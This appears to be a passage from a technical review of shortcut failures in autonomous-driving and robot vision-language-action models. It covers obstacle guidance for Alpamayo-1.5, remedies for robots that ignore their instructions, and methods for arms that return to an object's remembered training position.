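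The first part discourages excessive speed and reversing. Its target speed is never below the car's current speed, so it does not demand braking by itself. The second part does the braking, by penalising any travel beyond a safe stopping distance, and the third discourages jerky driving. The safe distance is

d_safe = max(d − ℓ − L − b, 1)

where *d* is the distance to the centre of the obstacle, ℓ half its length, *L* the distance from the car's rear axle to its front, and *b* a safety margin. Suppose these are 20, 2, 4 and 1 m. The car should then travel no more than 13 m. A point 18 m along the path exceeds this by 5 m and adds a penalty of about 25 before weighting, while a point at 12 m adds almost nothing.

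Computing the correction takes 3.8 milliseconds, compared with 2.30 seconds for the whole plan. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) uses a similar method for a robot arm, making the smallest change that avoids a predicted collision. It also depends on knowing where the obstacles are.

### Results with exact obstacle positions

Cercola and colleagues first gave the energy the true position and length of each obstacle and kept the constraint on. Intrusions fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to zero. The cars were very cautious, staying a median of 18 m (about four car lengths) from the stopped vehicle at their closest point. The researchers describe the test as a diagnosis rather than a system for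 use on the road.

They conclude that the generator could already produce a safe stop. This is probably right, because the model's own plans brake almost to a stop at 8 m, and in the trials of Nguyen and colleagues it stopped completely without guidance. The experiment alone is weaker support than it seems, because strong enough guidance could force a stop from a generator that would never plan one.

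Across the 273 recorded moments, guidance made the planned distance correlate much more strongly with the distance to the object (0.678) than with the car's speed (0.177). Cercola and colleagues present this as a reversal of the fault. But a constraint defined by the obstacle's distance would probably produce this effect by itself, and here it also shortened the path for parked vehicles that the car could have passed.

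The researchers also argue that guidance does more than picking the best of several unguided plans. In 21.5% of real scenes, all six of the model's unguided paths intruded, so there was no safe one to choose, and guidance cleared 91% of these scenes. But this would mean that at least 21.5% of all unguided paths intruded, and the researchers report only 2.5% for the 273 recorded moments. They do not explain the difference, which could come from a different set of scenes or cameras.

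### Guidance from the model's own features

A car on the road has no exact record of where obstacles are, so Cercola and colleagues trained small decoders to estimate from the model's visual features whether an obstacle was present and how far away it was. They used these estimates in place of the exact values in the energy and kept the obstacle's half-length at 2 m throughout.

The simplest decoder used summary statistics of the features, such as their average over the whole image. These statistics discard each feature's location in the image, and at the new sites the decoder overestimated the distance to nearby obstacles. Adding the telephoto camera helped, but a small attention network that kept the spatial layout helped more, even without that camera.

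| Source of the obstacle's position | Intrusions, original sites | Intrusions, new sites | Average distance error, new sites | Hazards detected, new sites |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No guidance | 58.1% | 65.0% | – | – |
| Summary statistics, wide camera | 13.4% | 28.6% | 3.28 m | 55% |
| Summary statistics, wide and telephoto | 16.1% | 18.5% | 2.43 m | 66% |
| Attention network, wide camera | 16.3% | 11.7% | 2.21 m | 81% |
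| Exact geometry | 14.5% | 6.0% | – | – |

The fall from 65.0% to 11.7% at sites the decoders were not trained on shows that the frozen features contain most of the information the constraint needs, at least within CARLA. Training the decoders still requires labelled examples of obstacles.

Unnecessary braking is the main difficulty. At the original sites, the simplest decoder had fewer intrusions than exact geometry, but it also shortened the planned path by 4.63 m on empty roads. The attention network did not shorten paths on empty roads. However, the new sites had only 12 empty-road scenes. Even if these scenes were independent and the constraint stayed off in all of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level.

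The decoders trained in CARLA transferred much less well to AlpaSim's images, where they could no longer tell drives with a hazard from those without one. Retraining on the new images restored detection and distance estimates, but the decoders still had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one. A car using them might brake for ordinary traffic it should follow. The closed-loop test with no collisions avoided this problem because the researchers supplied the exact position and never switched the constraint off.

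On a separate set of scenes, they tested whether the model's written reasoning could help decide when to brake:

| Signal that switches the constraint on | Hazards detected | False stops in normal driving |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visual detector | 71% | 11% |
| Written reasoning | 55% | 15% |
| Either one | 87% | 18% |

The text identified some hazards that this visual detector missed. With the better detector from the guidance experiments, adding the text raised detection by only 0.9 percentage points but also raised false alarms by 16.7 points. Even the lowest false-stop rate in the table, 11%, would be far too high for everyday driving.

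### Simulated hazards and other models

Every hazard in these experiments was artificial because recorded driving contains so few real ones. Using strict criteria, Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of nuScenes frames in which a car is still driving at speed toward a stationary obstacle in its path. Their results can show how the model responds to such an obstacle in simulation, but not how often it would crash on a real road.

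Tests on real photographs give some evidence that objects in the street affect the planned path. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested the preceding model, Alpamayo 1, by using image-editing software to erase one object at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes. Vehicles and pedestrians in the car's path had the most influence on the plan, and erasing a red traffic light moved the end of the path by 2.24 m on average, compared with 0.67 m for a green one. But when they repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three. They also gave the model a single still image with the other cameras blanked, which is far from its normal input.

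The full diagnosis covers only Alpamayo-1.5. NVIDIA released the weights of a newer model, the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026. It describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres and are used to train smaller models for cars, and it expects the first production vehicles with such models around late 2026 or early 2027. The experiments on Alpamayo-1.5 cannot show whether a smaller model would inherit its teacher's weak response to obstacles or lose it through further training.

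Similar failures appear in models with other designs. *Act on What You See* (2026) found that a robot navigation model steered around obstacles according to how strongly they contrasted with the background, and did not consistently treat people differently from objects. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) describes a navigation model whose activations encoded whether a collision was imminent and whether an obstacle was a person, but the model did not use either piece of information to avoid obstacles.

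Cercola and colleagues also tested Senna, a driving model that outputs its decision as text. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle ahead, even though it often mentioned the vehicle. Changing the speed given in its prompt did change how often it braked.

Their results for VaVAM, which plans from video and receives no ego state, suggest that removing the speed reading would not be enough. VaVAM's planned paths overlapped obstacles much less often than Alpamayo-1.5's, but in closed-loop driving the two models crashed in the same scenes at the same rate, and VaVAM left the road in most runs. When the researchers replaced VaVAM's video with one repeated frame, its paths became too short to reach any obstacle. The model had apparently been inferring its speed from movement between frames, much as Wen and colleagues' copycat networks recovered the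 previous action from two successive observations.

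## Robot arms that ignore the instruction

A robot arm can ignore its instruction if the camera image is enough to identify the task, just as a driving model can ignore its cameras because the car's own motion predicts most of the path.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) with its instructions masked and tested it on 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household environment. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions.

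At 50 trials per task, a gap of about three points could be chance, but the differences on individual tasks were large. The model without instructions did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%) and much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). Removing the instruction is unlikely to make a robot better at handling bottles, so some of these differences probably come from variation between training runs. Lian and colleagues took the 47.8% from published results rather than training that model alongside their own.

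### What robots can do without instructions

Lian and colleagues ran a second pilot on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. In three of the suites, each scene has only one task. In the Goal suite, all the tasks share one scene, so only the instruction specifies which one the robot should do.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They took three trained models and deleted the instruction when the robot ran. The models were OpenVLA-OFT, which has seven billion parameters, the smaller π0, and π0's successor, π0.5. The table gives success rates from both studies.

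| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lian and colleagues' baseline | Present | 97.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| Same design | Absent in training and testing | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Present | 97.6% | 98.4% | 94.5% | 97.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Deleted for the test | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0 | Present | 96.8% | 98.8% | 85.2% | 95.8% |
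| π0 | Deleted for the test | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | Present | 98.8% | 98.2% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Deleted for the test | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |

On the Goal suite, three of the four models scored about 10% without instructions, which is what a robot would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. With instructions, all four scored above 95%. The models had therefore learned to use the instructions in the suite where the image alone does not show which task to do.

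π0 lost far more than the other models on the remaining suites. It may depend more on its instructions, or an empty instruction may disturb it more because it never met one in training.

In a third pilot, Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The model's loss in predicting the recorded actions was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with instructions. The model then almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images differ from the recordings. Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable and treat the SimplerEnv failure as their key evidence for a visual shortcut.

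This pilot supports their case less well than the other two. A loss of 0.13 is more than 60% higher than 0.08, and the ordinary model succeeded in 55.2% of SimplerEnv trials, so it is very unlikely to have followed the same vision-only rule. All three pilots also used a model trained without instructions, but testing whether an ordinary model ignores its instruction requires changing the instruction.

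### New instructions in familiar scenes

Two benchmarks from 2025 drew attention to the problem. One of them, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), concluded that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect memorised mappings from the training set. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the standard LIBERO-PRO protocol makes object, position, semantic and task changes to each suite and runs 20 trials per task.

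LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 tasks and seven kinds of change, including changes to the instructions. Hou and Zhao (2026) report in *LangGap* that the instruction changes reduced success by 25.3%, the second-smallest drop of the seven. They interpret this as a sign that models ignore the words. That inference is weak because the changes included paraphrases, and a model that understood its instruction would also do the same thing after a paraphrase. Changing the instruction's meaning is a better test.

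Fang and colleagues built such a test, LIBERO-CF, by keeping LIBERO's scene layouts but changing the instruction to a different task that the robot could do there. The new target might be an object that was only background in training. The test has 50 tasks, some with objects that never appeared in the models' LIBERO training, and the researchers ran each task 50 times. They recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the robot completed the new task, and how often it completed the original training task instead. They also tested X-VLA, a model with 0.9 billion parameters.

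| Model | Ordinary LIBERO success | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | – | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

The last column is the best evidence of a shortcut, because a merely clumsy robot would not complete a task that nobody had requested. When Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from the scenes in one suite, the first three models' average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had been drawing the robots away from the right one, but they still failed in most trials without it, so some of the new tasks were probably beyond their skill.

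LangGap changes one part of the instruction at a time while keeping the layout fixed. Hou and Zhao took 40 original LIBERO tasks and wrote 59 new ones for the same scenes, checking in the simulator that each was physically possible. Over 20 trials per task, π0.5 succeeded 93.8% of the time on the original tasks and 21.4% of the time on the new ones.

| Part of the instruction changed | Example | New tasks | π0.5 success |
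|---|---|---:|---:|
| Object | Pick up the ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination | Place it on the stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0% |
| Which of two similar objects | Take the bowl by the plate, not the one by the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | Open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

Hou and Zhao conclude that the model almost completely ignores words for destinations. It succeeded in none of 260 trials, but LangGap counts only successes, so a robot that carried the bowl to the old plate gets the same score as one that headed for the stove and dropped the bowl. LIBERO-CF avoids this ambiguity by separately counting how often the robot performs the old task.

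Three other models succeeded in 2.7% to 8.6% of trials on the new tasks, but they also failed more than half of the original ones. In Hou and Zhao's tests, π0 scored 48.3% on the original tasks, about half the score Fang and colleagues report for it on LIBERO, so its failures on new instructions are weaker evidence about how it handles language.

Hou and Zhao also tried adding demonstrations of the new tasks. Training on 56 demonstrations of a single task raised π0.5's success on it from 3.75% to 90%. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the five from 0% to 28%, but only to 4% when all 40 original tasks were included. With 16 new and 40 original tasks, success was 20.4% across all 59 new tasks and fell to 85.5% on the original tasks.

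They see this as a fundamental difficulty in learning varied language. However, all the mixtures were trained for the same number of steps, so the model with 56 tasks got much less training on each one, and longer training might have helped.

### Evidence that words matter at some steps

Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions into ten languages and found that success fell by 30% to 50% when the instructions were not in English, so the robots were not ignoring their instructions altogether.

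Dong and colleagues also measured when the words matter during a task. At each step, they calculated how strongly the predicted action would respond to small changes in the model's representation of the words, and divided this by its response to small changes in the representation of the image. This ratio varied between steps, and the steps where it was high accounted for most of the failures. They then adjusted the model's internal state according to each step's sensitivity to the words, using similar states from English instructions. This substantially improved performance without retraining.

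The result conflicts with a finding that Hou and Zhao attribute to LIBERO-PRO, that models move identically even when the instruction is meaningless text. But foreign text is also an unfamiliar input that could disrupt the models, so the result does not prove that they understand their English instructions. The drop is about as large as those Fang and colleagues measured after deleting the instructions given to OpenVLA-OFT (28 points) and π0.5 (45 points), which is consistent with foreign text having much the same effect as no text.

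These findings are compatible if models use the instruction mainly in situations where the right action depended on it during training. A robot in the Goal scene needs the instruction to decide where to go, but probably needs it much less to close the gripper once it has arrived. If a scene always came with the same task in training, the model didn't need the instruction to learn what to do there, so a new instruction has little influence.

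### LangForce: a training reward for using the words

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, starts from two policies. One receives the image *v* and the instruction ℓ, and the other receives only the image. Bayes' rule gives

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side is zero when the instruction makes no difference to the probability of action *a*. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction from the image and action than from the image alone. Training to increase this quantity should favour actions that reflect the instruction. Its average over the data is the mutual information from the first section, so uncertainty about the instruction still limits that average.

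To put this into practice, they add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the language model's input. The action expert receives only the internal states at those tokens. Each training example then goes through the model in two orders:

1. In the order image, queries, instruction, the queries carry information from the image only, because the language model reads from left to right. The action expert learns a vision-only policy from them. The loss for this policy does not update the language model, which keeps that loss from teaching it the shortcut.
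2. In the order image, instruction, queries, the queries carry information from both. The action expert learns the full policy, which is the only one the robot uses after training.

The total loss is

L = (1 − λ) · L_full + λ · L_vision − β · [log p(ℓ | v, q) − log p(ℓ | v)]

Here *q* stands for the query states from the first order, λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1. During each update, the procedure treats the final term, log p(ℓ | v), as a constant.

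This loss does not do what the derivation calls for, because the states *q* come from the image alone and so cannot contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks. With the last term held constant, the bracket only rewards the model for predicting the instruction from the image. Lian and colleagues warn that such training can strengthen the shortcut. When they added a plain version of the loss to the baseline, the success rate in SimplerEnv rose only from 55.2% to 56.9%.

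LangForce nevertheless reached 66.5% there, though the reason for the improvement is unclear. The action queries alone brought success to 57.5%, using the two orders without the bracketed term brought it to 61.3%, and the bracketed term accounted for the rest. That last gain almost disappeared when β was 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the researchers compared these settings on the same four tasks they report.

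The LangForce paper offers further evidence that its method prevents the shortcut. On the Goal suite, the baseline predicted the instruction from the image with an error of 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 9.47 for LangForce. The paper describes the baseline as overconfident about the task. But if the suite's ten instructions are equally likely, a perfect predictor would have an error of only 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. Both models predicted the instructions very poorly, so the difference is weak evidence of overconfidence.

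### Counterfactual Action Guidance: exaggerating the effect of the words

Fang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), works on a finished model. It computes one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary model. Suppose the scene alone would send the gripper 10 cm to the left, towards a familiar object, and an instruction naming an object on the right reduces this to 6 cm, a shift of 4 cm. Raising ω to 1.5 increases the shift to 6 cm, so the gripper still moves left, but only by 4 cm. With ω at 3, the shift is 12 cm and the gripper moves 2 cm to the right.

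Fang and colleagues used a value of 1.5 for π0, π0.5 and X-VLA, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more heavily on the image. Values that were too high made the robot's movements inaccurate. The method also cannot help when the words do not affect the action at all.

The action without an instruction can come from the same model, given an empty instruction, or from a second model trained only on images. For π0.5, success on LIBERO-CF rose from 13.2% to 16.8% with the same model and to 21.7% with a second one. Fang and colleagues also tried training one model that sometimes receives no instruction, a standard approach in image generation. On the suite with spatial instructions, this reduced success from 24.4% to 3.7%, apparently because it weakened the link between words and actions.

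CAG was better at suppressing the old task than at producing the new one. With CAG, a second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the old task in 41.0% of trials, down from 78.6%, but its success rate on the new task rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance cannot give a model a skill it lacks.

### Attention knockout and task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues looked inside the models from their camera-angle experiment to find where the visual cue affects the action. They swapped the angles between the two tasks and compared *h*, the internal state from which the model produces its action, with two averages from training: c_task, for the same instruction as the test, and c_cue, for the same camera angle.

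m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The action margin, *m*, is positive when the state is closer to the one for the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin ranked the models in nearly the same order as their shortcut rates did (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The margin can be calculated without running the robot.

They then used attention knockout, which prevents the action tokens from drawing information from one source at a chosen layer: the images, the instruction, the robot's own state or the other action tokens. If blocking a source lowers the margin, that source had been pushing the action towards the visual cue.

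In the three models plotted, the images shifted the action towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers. This correction was weak or reversed in the models more prone to shortcuts. Unlike a decoder, attention knockout tests influence, but only on an internal state, not on the robot's movement.

These findings led to task scrubbing, which tries to make the visual cue harder to use during training. A small classifier learns to identify the task from the average of the image features. The total loss is L_action + w · L_task, where L_task is the classifier's error, but the training procedure reverses the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the visual encoder. For a visual weight θ and learning rate η, the update is therefore

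θ ← θ − η · (∂L_action/∂θ − w · ∂L_task/∂θ)

The encoder learns features that help predict the action but make the task harder to classify. Gerigk and colleagues add a small trainable adapter to models whose encoder is normally frozen.

Scrubbing does not erase the cue, because decoders trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the encoder keeps changing how it represents the cue, so the rest of the model learns to depend on the words, which stay the same. As support, they report that scrubbing raised the "language share", the influence of the instruction on the action state relative to that of the cue.

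A control experiment casts doubt on this support. When they directly penalised attention to the image, the language share rose above 90% in every model they evaluated, yet π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped trials and π0.5 in 79%. *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts attention while the robot runs, using a method called IGAR. IGAR made π0 much less likely to complete tasks when given impossible instructions in the Goal suite but had little effect on π0.5.

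Scrubbing reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0%. It was less reliable for π0.5, which still took the shortcut about 90% of the time in one of three training runs. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle before scrubbing, but it succeeded in only 10% of the swapped trials. Scrubbing raised its success rate to 73%, so the method must also help with unfamiliar pairings in some way other than preventing the shortcut.

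### Gains, costs and trials on physical robots

The table below compares success before and after each remedy. The CAG results are for the version with a second model.

| Remedy and model | Changed instructions or cues, simulation | Ordinary tasks, simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | No test on LIBERO-CF or LangGap | LIBERO: 96.5% to 98.4%; RoboCasa: 47.8% to 52.6% | Picking vegetables: 71 to 97 of 120 |
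| CAG, π0.5 | LIBERO-CF: 13.2% to 21.7% | No figures | New instructions: 46 to 73 of 120; ordinary tasks: 48 to 52 of 60 |
| Task scrubbing, π0 | Swapped camera angles: 0% to 48% | 70% to 69% | No trials |
| Task scrubbing, π0.5 | Swapped camera angles: 0% to 28% | 66% to 45% | No trials |
| Task scrubbing, SmolVLA | Swapped camera angles: 10% to 73% | 62% to 74% | Swapped cup colour and background: 47.5% to 92.5%; ordinary pairings: 100% to 97.5% |

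Task scrubbing produced larger gains, but on a much easier test, so the gains do not show that it is the better remedy. In Gerigk and colleagues' test, the robot had practised both tasks, and only their pairing with the camera angle was new. LIBERO-CF tests the robot on tasks it had rarely or never practised in that scene.

LangForce's physical trials required the robot to choose the right object, but its training did too. Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, so the robot could not identify the task from the image alone. They also report successes without separating wrong choices from failed grasps. The trials show that the robot performed better, but not that it overcame a visual shortcut.

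Fang and colleagues designed their physical test to create the shortcut. In each scene, they trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one of each alternative. One scene had three identical cups in a row, and most of the training was on the middle one. When they asked for the left or right cup, the robot went for the middle one in 15 of 20 trials. CAG reduced this only to 12. Across the six scenes in their main test, CAG raised success on the new instructions by 22.5 percentage points. Their reported average gain of 17.2 points also includes the well-practised tasks.

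CAG did not visibly reduce performance on those well-practised tasks, though ten trials of each are too few to detect a small drop. It increased the time to produce each sequence of 15 actions from 80 to 133 milliseconds, and its second model nearly doubled the memory required.

Task scrubbing adds almost no overhead to training, but it can reduce success on the original pairings. In a second simulator, RoboTwin, where the background colour revealed the task, π0's success rate on those pairings fell from 94% to 85% and π0.5's from 97% to 57%. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the weight *w* for each model and setting based partly on how well the model did on the swapped cases. An engineer who did not know which cue to swap could not choose *w* this way, and Gerigk and colleagues have not found a way to set it from ordinary tasks alone.

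The experiments tested scrubbing only on pairs of tasks. With many tasks, the objects in view would help identify the task, but the robot would also need to see them to perform the task. Scrubbing might then interfere with useful visual information, such as whether there is a drawer to open.

A few extra demonstrations may help as much as guidance. On four of Fang and colleagues' physical tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of those tasks and in 22 of 40 with two demonstrations of each. Adding CAG raised these counts to 8 and 30. With no demonstrations, all 8 successes with CAG were on one task, placing a cup on a plate, which the robot could already sometimes do.

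## Robot arms that follow the instruction to the wrong place

A robot can respond to an instruction and still not go to the object the instruction names. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up a can of alphabet soup that always stood in the same spot. Someone then swaps the soup with the butter, about 18 cm away, and repeats the instruction to pick up the soup. The arm goes to the soup's old spot and grasps the butter.

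*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on π0.5 in simulation. The gripper first closed at the soup's old spot in 29 of 50 trials. The paper calls this an instruction shortcut, because the instruction sends the arm to where the object stood in training and the object's current position has too little effect.

Whereas the robots in the previous section could often infer the task from the image with little use of the instruction, a robot here can infer an object's location from the instruction with little use of the image. In LIBERO's Object suite, the named object is in the same place in all of a task's demonstrations. Finding the soup and remembering its usual place therefore produce the same movement, and nearly the same training loss.

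### Remembered scenes and remembered words

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on five Object tasks, using two kinds of change from *LIBERO-PRO*. The first swaps the positions of the named object and another object but keeps the instruction. An arm that still goes to the old position could be following either the familiar scene or the familiar words. To distinguish these, the second change keeps the scene but names a different object in it. They chose scenes where that object was not in the position it had in its own training task. An arm following the scene would go to the scene's usual target, while an arm following the words would go to the named object's position in training.

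The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed, which distinguishes choosing the wrong target from grasping clumsily. Each model had 100 or 200 trials per test.

| Model | Object moved: closed at its old place | Object moved: closed on the object | New object named: closed at the scene's usual target | New object named: closed at that object's training place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
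| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% |

All six models usually returned to the old place when the object moved, but the second test shows that they did so for different reasons. The three π models followed the instruction, while the other three mostly followed the scene. This fits Fang and colleagues' finding that deleting the instruction removed most of π0's success on the Object suite but almost none of OpenVLA-OFT's.

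The arm adapts its movements rather than simply replaying a fixed one. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, swapped two objects and shifted them slightly from their usual spots. In all nine such trials, π0.5 adjusted its movement to the shift but went to the wrong object, the one now standing where the named object used to be. Across 381 trials with changed scenes or instructions, 69% of π0.5's movements followed a familiar behaviour and only 4% had no coherent pattern.

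### Blocking the two routes from words to action

The arm's return to the old place does not show whether π0.5 can locate the object in its new position. *Encoded but Not in Control* found that robot policies can contain recoverable information about the target and still choose the wrong object. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such information affects the arm's movement.

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the action by two routes. In the first, which the researchers call the grounding pathway, the image tokens can attend to the instruction, so the word "soup" can change how the model represents the part of the image that shows the soup. The action tokens, from which the model produces its movement, then attend to the image tokens. In the second, the action tokens can attend to the instruction directly.

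The researchers used an attention mask to block each route in every layer, as in Gerigk and colleagues' attention knockout. They left the image and the instruction unchanged and ran 200 trials with moved objects in each condition.

| Route blocked in π0.5 | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
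| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The counts of how often the arm closed on the moved object exclude successes in two of the five tasks. In those two, the object's new position was one that other tasks had used in training, so the arm might have gone there because of that training. With those tasks included, blocking the direct route raised the count from 43 to 104.

The opposite effects of the two masks are good evidence that π0.5 locates the moved object at least some of the time, and that the direct influence of the words often outweighs information about its location. If π0.5 had been unable to locate the object, blocking the direct route should not have helped. With that route blocked, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes, so this mask, though unfamiliar to the model, does not seem to have disrupted it in general.

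To test what information the action tokens get directly from the instruction, the researchers gave them a different instruction from the one the image tokens received. In a task with orange juice, when the action tokens' instruction named another object, the gripper went to that object's training location in 16 of 50 trials. It never went there when the action tokens received the original instruction or none. This is strong evidence that the model memorized where the object was during training, though the experiment covered only two tasks.

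The masks only partly separate the shortcut from visual grounding. With both routes blocked, the instruction could not affect the action, yet the gripper still closed at one of the suite's two training places in 160 of 200 trials. The scene alone must therefore account for part of the tendency to go to familiar places. The direct route is also not purely textual, because the instruction tokens already carry information from the image.

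π0 fails in the same way for a different reason. With its direct route blocked, it still closed at the old place in 198 of 200 trials and never on the moved object. The attention from the object's name also did not follow the object to its new position, as it did in π0.5. Weakening the direct influence of the words cannot help much if the model has no useful visual information to take over.

### Pathway-Separated Guidance

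Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, turns the masks into a correction while the robot runs. Like Alpamayo-1.5, π0.5 builds its actions step by step with flow matching. At each step, PSG calculates the predicted direction, *v*, with all connections intact and again with each route masked:

v_g = v − v[image cannot read object names]

v_d = v − v[action cannot read instruction]

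v_PSG = v + a · v_g − b · v_d

Here v_g is the contribution of the visual route and v_d that of the direct route. The researchers set *a* to 5, which strongly amplifies the visual contribution, and *b* to 1, which removes the direct one. For v_g, they mask only the main camera's access to the object names. PSG changes the arm's motion but not the command that opens and closes the gripper. It needs no further training and no object coordinates.

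The formula also explains why strengthening the instruction's whole effect on the action can make the failure worse. Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) does this, so it amplifies the visual and direct routes together. In an invented example, positive numbers mean movement towards the moved object and negative numbers mean movement towards its old place. Suppose the action is 0 without an instruction, the visual route contributes +1 and the direct route contributes −3. The ordinary model's action is then −2. CAG at a strength of 1.5 gives 1.5 × (−2) = −3, which is further in the wrong direction. PSG gives −2 + 5 × 1 − 1 × (−3) = +6, which is towards the moved object.

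This happened with the alphabet soup, which π0.5 reached in 21 of 50 trials without CAG but only 5 with it. With CAG, the gripper mostly closed on the butter instead. For the orange juice, CAG raised the number of successful reaches from 14 to 47. The difference fits the test of the direct route, in which the soup instruction consistently drew the arm to the soup's old place but the juice instruction had no such consistent effect.

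| Task success in simulation | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| Objects moved, Object suite | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Objects moved, Goal suite | 33.2% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Objects moved, Spatial suite | 45.2% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| New instructions, LIBERO-PRO | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| New instructions, LIBERO-CF | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
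| Changed layouts, LIBERO-Plus | 85.8% | 75.9% | 82.5% |

PSG helped most when objects moved. It was no better than CAG on new instructions in LIBERO-CF, and it slightly reduced success on the original tasks and on LIBERO-Plus layouts. CAG lost nine points on the original tasks, but Fang and colleagues' much smaller physical trials showed no such loss.

Each figure for moved objects comes from 500 trials, and a repeat on the Object suite with different random noise gave almost the same result. The researchers chose *a* and *b* partly on tasks and starting positions that they also used in the evaluation. On the 280 Object trials where neither the task nor the starting position had been used to choose *a* and *b*, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%, a clear improvement but smaller than the headline one.

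The gains were also uneven. On four of the ten Object tasks, PSG reached the moved object in at most one of 50 trials. In one of these tasks, the name "barbecue sauce" did not direct the model's attention to the right bottle, so PSG had little visual information to amplify. PSG reached the orange juice in every trial but completed that task in only 14%.

Distance mattered too. In separate Goal scenes where the target was more than 30 cm from its training position, π0.5 reached the target in 24% of trials without PSG and 50% with it, but its success rate rose only from 6% to 13%. When the researchers replaced the visual contribution with a push towards the object's true position, the arm reached the object in 81% of trials and succeeded in 18%. A stronger location signal would help the arm reach the target, but the robot would still often fail at the rest of the task.

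PSG takes about 0.25 seconds to produce each sequence of actions, compared with about 0.16 for the ordinary model. The researchers tested PSG only in simulation, with one type of arm, and the only other model they tried was π0. With π0, PSG reached the moved object in 6 of 500 trials and never completed the task.

### Training the same words with different movements

Chen and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut during training and tested their method on a physical arm. The method, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, adds demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. In LIBERO, they mirrored or shifted a scene, transformed the recorded path to match and kept the replays that succeeded. Each training update then paired a demonstration with its altered version. Average success after position swaps in LIBERO-PRO rose from 36% to 59%.

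The altered scene also has to look different from the original. When the researchers mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, the required movement changed but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The instruction no longer determined the movement, and the image did not clearly show which movement was right.

In an experiment on a physical UR5e arm, each of the compared models was trained on 400 demonstrations. When objects were in positions absent from training, success rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. This is much stronger evidence of practical benefit than a simulated result, though 40 trials on one arm cover few situations. *RageVLA* (2026) applies a similar idea in simulation by placing every object at a random position and orientation, so that an object's identity no longer predicts its location.

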